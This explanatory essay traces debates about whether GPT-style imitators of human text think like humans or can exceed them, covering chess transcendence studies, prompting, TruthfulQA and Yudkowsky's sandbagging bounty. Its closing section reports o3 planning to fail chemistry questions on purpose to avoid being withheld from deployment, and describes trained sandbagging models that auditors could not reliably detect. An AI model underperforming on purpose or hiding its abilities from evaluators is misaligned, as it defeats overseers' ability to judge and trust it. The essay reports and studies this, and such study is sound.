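| Authors | Chosen people who try to follow instructions | Millions of people, mostly unknown |
| What the author was responding to | Recorded | Usually missing |
| Purpose | Jobs like those the copies will do | Anything from homework to fraud |
| Help with unclear cases | The operators can ask the household | The authors aren't available |

Without author labels on the text, it is hard to choose whom a model should imitate. In Cohen's plan for learning from several households, each observation is labelled with a household's number, so operators who want the second household's response put "[2]" in front of the observation. GPT-3's users can choose whom to imitate by writing a prompt, but this works less reliably. A page that begins by introducing a brilliant safety researcher might be an interview with one, a short story or a joke, and a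 good predictor has to allow for all of these.

Web pages also tend to show finished work. To imitate researchers, a model must learn how people notice that an idea is failing and what they try next, but writers usually delete their false starts. Cohen's recordings would have kept everything the household typed, including mistakes. Branwen had proposed recording even more. *WBE and DRL* (2018) describes recording people's brain activity while they look at images, then training a network to match it. With data from enough people, the network might learn the general algorithm that each brain carries out in a slightly different way. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could learn about people's thinking only from text that people had chosen to publish.

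## Would an imitator of humans be humanlike, or limited to human ability?

Cohen's household and Gurkenglas's team of simulated researchers would be safe only if the copies thought enough like people. Many people also assumed that copies could never become much more capable than the people they learned from. Either claim could be true without the other. In July 2020 orthonormal questioned both in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, which compared the GPT models to stages in a child's growth.

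### The mimic species

Orthonormal argued that two people resemble each other because their brains have the same basic design and they grew up in similar environments, so they are likely to be alike even in ways that nobody has checked. A mimic species resembles the species it copies only where the mimicry is rewarded. A hoverfly, for example, has a wasp's stripes because birds avoid them, but it has no sting and has the insides of a fly.

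In this argument, GPT is a mimic that training rewards for giving high probability to a person's words, however it arrives at them. orthonormal therefore expected its internal workings to be alien, and saw no guarantee that it would keep acting like a person outside its training data. This matters for Cohen and Hutter's later argument that imitation is safe, which depends on the model continuing to imitate people even when it has abilities no person has had.

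The analogy fits how GPT-3 learned. A person reading nonstop at a quarter of a second per token would need almost 2,400 years to read the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on. Some of its mistakes were also unlike a person's, such as failing at five-digit sums after mastering two-digit ones.

A hoverfly only has to look enough like a wasp to fool a bird at a glance, while GPT-3's training tested it on recipes, proofs, quarrels and almost everything else people write. The broader the test, the fewer ways an imitator has to pass it without also resembling the original internally. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and so writes 52 − 38 = 26. The easiest way to predict the pupil's next answer is to follow the same wrong procedure. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made this point about systematic errors in a 2023 comment on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

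Shared data may also lead to shared concepts. People and language models both have to deal with a world that contains trees, debts and lies, so both have a use for those ideas. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post mentioned papers that found correlations between transformers' internal representations and electrode recordings from human brains, but thought it would take decades more study to learn much from this.

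Even where a model's concepts match human ones, its internal mechanisms may look bizarre. This isn't much evidence that the model thinks unlike a person, because people would find their own brains alien at this level too. Claude, for example, uses a six-dimensional curve to predict line breaks. When Scott Alexander looked for a human equivalent for his Astral Codex Ten essay, he found researchers who describe the brain cells that track a person's location in terms of doughnut-like shapes in many dimensions.

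Paul Christiano, commenting on the same 2023 post, suggested a better test. A model might think in order to predict what a person would say, or it might do its most useful thinking by predicting the steps a person would take. To find out which, researchers could ask a model for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict what someone would write while working it out step by step. If the second method gives better answers, the model is getting some of its ability from human ways of thinking. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since a model has also learned things about news stories that people don't know.

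Writing out reasoning steps has since helped models a great deal with hard problems, which suggests that copying human reasoning matters. But developers have also rewarded models for reasoning that reaches correct answers, so copying may not explain all of the benefit. A model can also write humanlike steps while the computation that produces each word is quite different from human thought.

orthonormal's warning about unfamiliar situations has held up better than the prediction of an alien interior. Shared concepts make it more likely that a model will behave like a person in a new situation, but they don't guarantee it. The most useful evidence would come from situations that the training text doesn't cover, where researchers could check whether models and people make the same mistakes.

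### Did GPT-3 become abler without becoming more aligned?

In the comments on *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, Sammy Martin and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether GPT-3 already showed ability growing without alignment. The answer depends on which part of alignment one means.

GPT-3 could write both a doctor's advice and a swindler's letter more convincingly than GPT-2, because predicting either one lowers the loss. Suppose that 70% of the replies to a question on a health forum are wrong. A weak model might continue the page with gibberish. A better one would give a fluent wrong answer about 70% of the time, because nothing in pretraining would push it to prefer the correct replies. Those fluent wrong answers could do more harm than gibberish.

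On the other hand, GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at working out from a few examples what a user wanted done. To predict what people write, a model has to learn a lot about what they want, and developers could later draw on that knowledge when they trained assistants. GPT-3 is a good example of ability growing without any greater inclination to help, but its knowledge of what people want grew too.

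### Predicting a result that took years to get

The same post remarked that imitating human patterns may take more cognitive power than producing them. Nearly three years later, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (April 2023) developed this idea into an argument against a human-level limit. One commenter had heard skilled Google engineers defend such a limit by arguing that the internet is only as intelligent as humans.

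One of Yudkowsky's examples is the results section of a scientific paper. Suppose researchers spend three years testing a drug, then write that it lowered blood pressure by 11 points. They can copy the number from their data, but a model has to predict it from the paper's description of the drug and the patients.

If the model considers 20 numbers equally likely, its penalty on that token is ln 20, or about 3.0. A specialist who could narrow them down to 10 would get 2.3, and a model that understood the drug well enough to narrow them down to 4 would get 1.4. Training would favour that improvement even if no person could predict the number that well.

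Lists of products of primes, with their factors, are a starker example of this. It is easy to multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but someone predicting what follows "8,633 =" has to find the factors. A computer can still multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but there is no known practical way to recover them from their product. Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT to do this either. The example shows only that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the person or program that produced the text.

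Human mistakes can also make imitation harder. In Yudkowsky's comparison, an actress who knows someone well enough can guess which errors they will make and act them out without being as error-prone herself. Similarly, a model that imitates a weak student's essay may be able to write a better one.

The LessWrong post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives another reason to doubt the limit. People aren't the only source of the text they post. The post describes text as the work of the whole universe, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard. For example, if someone puts games between copies of the chess program Stockfish on the web, a model has to play at Stockfish's level to predict the moves well. The post doesn't claim that any particular network could learn to play that well.

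### People also face an endless prediction task

Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPT ended up thinking like one. Kulveit agreed that learning to predict text doesn't stop at human intelligence, but thought Yudkowsky's reasoning was wrong.

Kulveit wrote that brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his had worked on the data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, and predicting that data involves predicting the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions. To predict everything a person might ever see, a brain would have to understand everything about the observable universe, and a perfect text predictor would need roughly the same understanding. In his view, people differ from GPT in the data they receive, how they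 are built and the resources they have.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, 2023), a workshop paper from later that year, extends the comparison. It draws on a neuroscience theory in which a creature reduces its prediction errors both by learning and by acting on the world, and treats language models as an unusual example of such a creature. A model in pretraining gets none of the constant feedback that people get about the effects of their actions. The paper considers what might happen if developers provided that feedback, including the possibility that models would try to make the world more predictable.

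Yudkowsky replied under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had meant only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit answered that this is little evidence of whether GPT or a human is more capable. A phone can store a random number with 50,000 digits and a person can't, but people can do many things that a phone can't.

He added that GPT-4 was superhuman mainly in breadth. One person would be far worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to a hundred million customers, but might do better than the software for a single customer they had studied closely. Similarly, GPT-4 had to model the writing of all humanity, a task that a single human mind isn't suited to. Kulveit thought that if every person studied one other person and predicted only what that person wrote, humanity as a whole would probably do significantly better than GPT-4.

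The difficulty of a task is also a poor guide to how well a system will do it. Christiano illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program with no skill can ignore the coded message, play at random, and still win a third of its games.

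Distinguishing what training rewards from what a model achieves settles most of this dispute. Yudkowsky was right that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond human level. Shlegeris and colleagues found that small models predicted web text better than people did, which confirms that there is room to improve on human performance. Kulveit was right that we can't infer from this how capable a given network will become. Nor does a *harder* task imply that a model will think unlike a person. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that this depends on whether the task is *different*.

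### Amateur games and a better player

In the same discussion, a commenter called titotal imagined training an advanced GPT on every human chess game, with all games played by computers removed. titotal argued that the GPT would learn a lot about how the champion Magnus Carlsen plays, but that the chess engine Stockfish would still easily beat it, because Stockfish is built to win and the GPT would be trained to play like a human.

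Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner before the moves, a user could start a new record with a win for White, and a good enough predictor would supply moves that win. This is a clever way to ask for better than typical human play. But when White wins a human game, Black's mistakes are often a bigger reason than White's brilliance, so the prompt may partly lead the model to predict that Black will play badly.

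Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran an experiment much like titotal's, but using amateurs' games. They trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in written records of chess games from Lichess. Each model saw only the moves and results of games by players below a certain rating, without the rules or a picture of the board. To rate a model, they had it play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and counted a game as lost if the model couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

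The model that learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, so they were clearly better than anyone they had learned from. By the usual rating formula, a 1500-rated player should score about 95% against someone rated 1000 and 76% against someone rated 1300.

They managed this only at a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always picks the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time, and otherwise divide evenly among six bad ones. A faithful imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model plays it nearly every time, because each bad move has a probability of only 10%. The effect is like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because their mistakes are split among several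 moves.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator can't beat its best source on average without lowering the sampling temperature, assuming that every source is equally likely to have supplied each example. The imitators beat their sources because a lower temperature made them less faithful. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, probably the decisive ones, where a weak player who had been doing reasonably well might blunder badly.

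Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most people share. If 60% of players make the same losing move in a position, a model at a temperature near zero makes it every time. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data. A rating of 1500 is far below a chess master's and even further below Stockfish's.

### Learning from specialists

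A model can also outdo a crowd without voting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three ways of outdoing a crowd, using experiments on GPT-2. They trained it further on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written as if by various experts. Because the facts were invented, GPT-2 couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

In the test of voting, each expert had only 20% of the facts right and made random mistakes about the rest. With 100 such experts, GPT-2 gave the right answer more than 80% of the time if it always chose its most likely answer, but its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert when it sampled at a temperature of 1. If only 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer, it can still win easily when the other 80 disagree with each other.

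Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also considered experts who write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that imitates this text faithfully will score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If they write equally about both fields, the model will score 60%, the same as each expert.

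For two experts, Abreu and colleagues state the condition as

average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0

where *r*ₐ and *r*_b are how well experts *a* and *b* do on a question, and *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the probabilities that each of them wrote the text about it. The better expert on a question has to be the likelier author. Here even an ordinary temperature can be enough, because the sources are no longer equally likely to have supplied each example. The web only partly meets this condition, since people also write confidently about things they don't understand.

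The third way is to combine facts known to different experts. One expert might know which town an inventor was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town. A model that has learned both facts may be able to name the river that runs through the inventor's birthplace, which neither expert could do alone. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when a general way of combining facts is simpler to learn than a separate answer to every question.

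This comes closest to discovery, and science offers many chances for it because no researcher can read every paper in even a few fields. But the facts have to be in the text, and the model has to work out how to combine them. None of the three experiments involves inventing a method that the sources lacked, as AlphaZero had to do when it learned chess by playing against itself.

### What the proofs of 2026 can settle

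A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested how pure prediction might exceed human ability. A future GPT given the prompt "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that has been verified extensively:" might write a valid proof, even if no human in its training data could have found one. The prompt describes a document that could plausibly exist one day, and the model would have to predict its contents.

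By 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no human had, so a system that begins by learning from human text can go beyond what people already know. The commenter's prompt might still have failed. Every supposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that GPT-3 could have learned from in 2020 was wrong or incomplete, so a predictor trained on them would probably produce another flawed proof.

The systems behind these results were also trained with rewards for correct answers, which GPT-3 was not. Such rewards can teach a model to use its knowledge in ways no author in its training data did, and can favour methods that work over methods people commonly use. If GPT-3's successors had been trained only to predict text, they might have found some of the same proofs, or they might have learned most of the necessary mathematics and still written like ordinary mathematicians.

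A fairer test would use a model with only pretraining, on text written before some date, and ask it for results that people or machines found later. Researchers would have to exclude text written by models trained with rewards, or the model would no longer be imitating only people. This filtering is harder now than in 2020, when OpenAI could collect web pages for GPT-3 that contained little machine-written text. By 2024, one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post was calling the question of what a pure predictor of human text could do "academic", because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

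## Did GPT-3 say what it knew?

Pretraining rewards a model for giving the answer a text's author would give, even when the model could produce a better one. People who got access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 soon encountered this when they found that a small change to the prompt could make the model look clever or stupid.

Suppose someone wants to know whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. (Studies have found no link.) One prompt is a forum post full of typos, in which the poster says their nan swears it does, followed by the start of a reply. The other is a newspaper column in which a rheumatologist answers readers' letters. Suppose also that careless writers say "yes" 80% of the time and experts 5% of the time. If the typos make it 90% likely that the reply comes from a careless writer, a good predictor gives "yes" a probability of

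0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%

If the column makes it 90% likely that an expert is writing, the probability of "yes" falls to 12.5%. A user who always takes the most likely answer gets "yes" in the forum and "no" in the column, though the model has the same information about joints in both cases.

### What better prompts revealed

In *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti (2020) asked GPT-3 for story openings. He used four slightly different prompts with the same made-up title and author, and published the first five openings from each. The quality still varied radically.

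More examples in the prompt didn't always help. Reynolds and McDonell found in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) that GPT-3 translated French better when the prompt had just the labels "French:" and "English:" than when it had the ten sample translations used in OpenAI's paper. GPT-3 may have continued the samples as if they were a story.

The most discussed case was WiC, the test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. One of its questions is whether "admit" means the same in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings of the prompt, and none worked well. Matt Brockman, an early user, beat chance by having GPT-3 write down what the word meant in each sentence before comparing the two meanings.

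Gwern Branwen put the improved score at over 70%. That seems too high, because Brockman (2023) reran the test on the original GPT-3 in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able …* and got 60%, about halfway between guessing and the 69% of a small fine-tuned model. Brockman had also found that GPT-3 did arithmetic several times better when the numbers had commas, so the poor scores on long sums were partly due to formatting.

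Branwen drew a general rule from cases like these: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A child is unlikely to do well on an IQ test by accident, but can easily do badly on purpose if they dislike the examiner. Similarly, one good answer shows that a model can produce it, while a bad answer may only mean that the prompt was bad. Branwen wanted critics to try a variety of prompts and settings before announcing that language models would never be able to do something.

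The rule is sound for a poem or a working program, which nobody produces by luck, but it is less safe for yes-or-no tests. Someone who tried 20 useless prompts on a test with 32 such questions could expect the best prompt to get about 21 right, or 66%, by luck. A prompt can also produce the right answers for the wrong reason. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, a blog post from that summer, reported that GPT-3 answered nonsense questions as if they made sense, for example by saying that the sun has one eye. Other users then wrote prompts that told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real", and it often did. Davis (2022) suspected that it was only picking out unusual questions, including sensible ones.

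### John and the parentheses

That July, Arthur Breitman tried to teach GPT-3 to recognise balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one after it. He used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, to act out a lesson with a student named John, who kept getting it wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this conversation could be the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is. GPT-3 might not have understood parentheses, or it might have predicted that John wouldn't understand them and written his mistakes accordingly. Yudkowsky found it scariest that nobody could tell which. He offered OpenAI $1,000 to show definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" sandbagged, or done worse than it could, in that conversation, and he expected the money to go unclaimed.

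A LessWrong commenter counted John's answers and found 18 of 32 correct. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The score is therefore consistent with a model that has no knowledge of parentheses, but equally consistent with a model portraying a student who has none. The commenter also noted that Breitman had cut some wrong feedback from the teacher. That feedback counts against the second explanation, since a teacher should know the answers.

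Others ran their own tests. One gave GPT-3 a direct prompt with no fictional characters, and it classified four short strings correctly on the first attempt. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16. Another found that GPT-3 could repair the parentheses in code such as f(f(f(x))) but did very badly with parentheses on their own.

A third person spent hours in AI Dungeon consulting mathematicians, a calculator and a simulated computer, and got mostly rubbish. They argued that if the model understood parentheses, its simulated computer would have handled them correctly, as real computers do. But AI Dungeon was a poor test of this, because its makers had trained the model further on adventure stories. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself questions that had stumped the AI Dungeon version, it got half of them right.

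GPT-3 probably understood parentheses poorly, and showed what it did understand better when prompted directly than in a game. All of this evidence can be explained without a hidden, more capable process that worked out the right answer and then wrote a wrong one for John.

Commenters suggested two ways to look for such a process. One was to compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when a clever character is speaking with the probability it assigns when a dim one is. A large difference would show that the character matters, but when the speaker is dim, the model might not use what it has learned about parentheses, and so never work out the answer. The other was to look for prompts that make the model wrong much more often than chance. A guesser would get at least 28 of the 32 questions wrong only about once in 100,000 tries. If John had got 28 wrong, something in the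 model would have to be distinguishing balanced strings from unbalanced ones, though it might have learned the labels backwards.

### Why "deception" may be the wrong word

Several commenters objected to the word "deliberately". One said that if you ask for a cartoon, you shouldn't be surprised to get a cartoon instead of a photograph. Breitman himself said that GPT-3 hadn't pretended anything, and that in a role-play with a stoner friend, it will predict that the friend doesn't know the answer.

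The clearest objection was that GPT-3 would be pretending only if it wrote a less likely continuation in order to achieve something else. If a struggling student would probably say "balanced", then "balanced" is a good prediction. A liar chooses words for their effect on what someone believes, and GPT-3's pretraining did not reward it for changing anyone's beliefs.

This is a good reason not to call GPT-3 a liar, but it doesn't help the user. Someone who takes the forum's advice about arthritis is misled even if nothing meant to mislead them. Someone testing whether a model can do something dangerous may wrongly conclude that it can't.

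### Demski's puns

Two weeks before the bounty, in *How "honest" is GPT-3?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked a related question about explanations. He took it from Paul Christiano, who worried about an AI that uses its understanding of the world to find answers people will rate highly, instead of using it to answer directly. Demski wondered whether a lesser version of this was already happening.

His example was a conversation in which Branwen asked GPT-3 for cat puns. GPT-3 offered "You didn't eat all my fish, did you?" and explained that "fish" could be replaced with "cats". The explanation was as odd as the pun. Demski saw three possibilities:

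- GPT-3 makes puns and explains them by unrelated methods, so its explanations have nothing to do with how it made the puns.
- It uses the same poor understanding of puns for both, and explains them as well as it can.
- It understands puns well but explains them badly, because people often do.

Demski guessed that GPT-3 used unrelated methods to make puns and to explain them. He suggested training it further on only puns to see whether its explanations improved too. If they did, the two skills would have to rely on some shared understanding. This still wouldn't prove that GPT-3 was being honest, because a model that hid its understanding would rely on it for both skills too.

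Branwen replied by testing whether GPT-3 could explain other people's jokes, and judged that it "fails abysmally". In one joke, a flight attendant tells a vulture with two dead raccoons that it may bring only one "carrion bag". GPT-3 explained what carrion is but never mentioned carry-on bags. It did better with "When is a door not a door? When it is ajar", explaining that a jar is a container and that an ajar door is open, but that joke is old and the web is full of explanations of it.

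By Branwen's own rule, a page of failures can't show that GPT-3 lacks an ability. Branwen's argument about tokens is stronger. GPT-3 receives "carrion" and "carry-on" as different numbered chunks of text, with no sign that they sound alike, so it has to learn each such pair separately. If that's right, GPT-3 understood little about puns, and no prompt would make it good at them.

Donald Hobson suggested another explanation for the nonsense. Most real conversations between people and AIs on the web involve older, worse programs, so a model continuing a line labelled "AI" might imitate their bad writing even if it could write better. Branwen had looked for this and noticed no difference between prompts that mentioned an AI and prompts that didn't. Perhaps this is because fictional AIs, who speak as well as anyone, outnumber the real ones in the training text.

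### Wentworth's bottleneck

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that July that getting GPT-3 to do what you want is already an alignment problem. The user has to write a prompt that, as the opening of a piece of human writing, would probably lead to what they want. In Wentworth's terms, the wrong answer about knuckles is an alignment failure because a better prompt fixes it, while GPT-3's failure at long addition is a capability failure because, he thought, no prompt would fix it.

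Wentworth considered capability the main limit in 2020. But developers knew how to improve capability by making models bigger, and they had no comparable plan for alignment. He therefore expected alignment to become the bottleneck and companies to start paying for ways around it, mostly crude tricks that were just good enough.

He thought the problem would be worst where models could do things people can't. A future model might be able to design a cheap fusion generator, but a prompt asking for the design wouldn't necessarily get it, since most human writing that claims to contain such a design is by cranks. Even if a user wrote headings such as "electric motor" and "water pump", each with a correct description, and then "fusion generator", the model might still produce science fiction.

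One commenter thought this made alignment sound like something OpenAI could solve with a few months of work on its interface, by collecting users' judgements of which outputs were correct and training on them. Wentworth answered that a model may well contain everything there is to know about what people value, but that the hard part is pointing to the right piece of that knowledge.

In January 2022 OpenAI did roughly what the commenter had proposed when it introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on people's demonstrations and preferences. OpenAI said this training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. Fortune (2022) noted that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence but already had an alignment problem with its only commercial product.

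The commenter was right that clumsy prompts were a temporary problem, and Wentworth was right that there would be money in fixing it. His harder case remains because raters reward the answer that looks best to them, which is close to what had worried Christiano. A rater who believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will reward the model for saying so, and few raters can check a design for a fusion generator.

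### Imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often models repeat false things that people believe. It used 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt telling it to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain. It answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people.

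The largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this from the arthritis example, since a model that imitates human writing better also reproduces more human mistakes. On similar questions that didn't involve a misconception, larger models did better, as usual. The pattern may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had discarded many draft questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. They also expected larger models to have more potential to be truthful, if someone could bring it out.

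OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 supports this. After pretraining, the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on these questions, but it improved a lot after training on people's preferences. More scale hadn't been enough to stop the model from repeating misconceptions, but it probably already had much of the knowledge it needed before that training.

### Models that fail on purpose

Some later models have done what Yudkowsky suspected of GPT-3. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research described a test in which the model o3 came across a document saying that developers would not deploy a model that scored too well in chemistry. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some of the questions wrong to stay under the limit. "Sandbagging" fits this much better than it fitted GPT-3, because the wrong answers were meant to affect something outside the text, namely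 whether o3 would be deployed. OpenAI had also trained o3 with rewards, and the researchers could read its reasoning, whereas nobody could read any reasoning behind John's lesson.

A model that doesn't write its plan down is much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from December 2025, one team trained several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to work out which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Looking at the answers didn't work, because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. Training the models a little on correct answers brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too.
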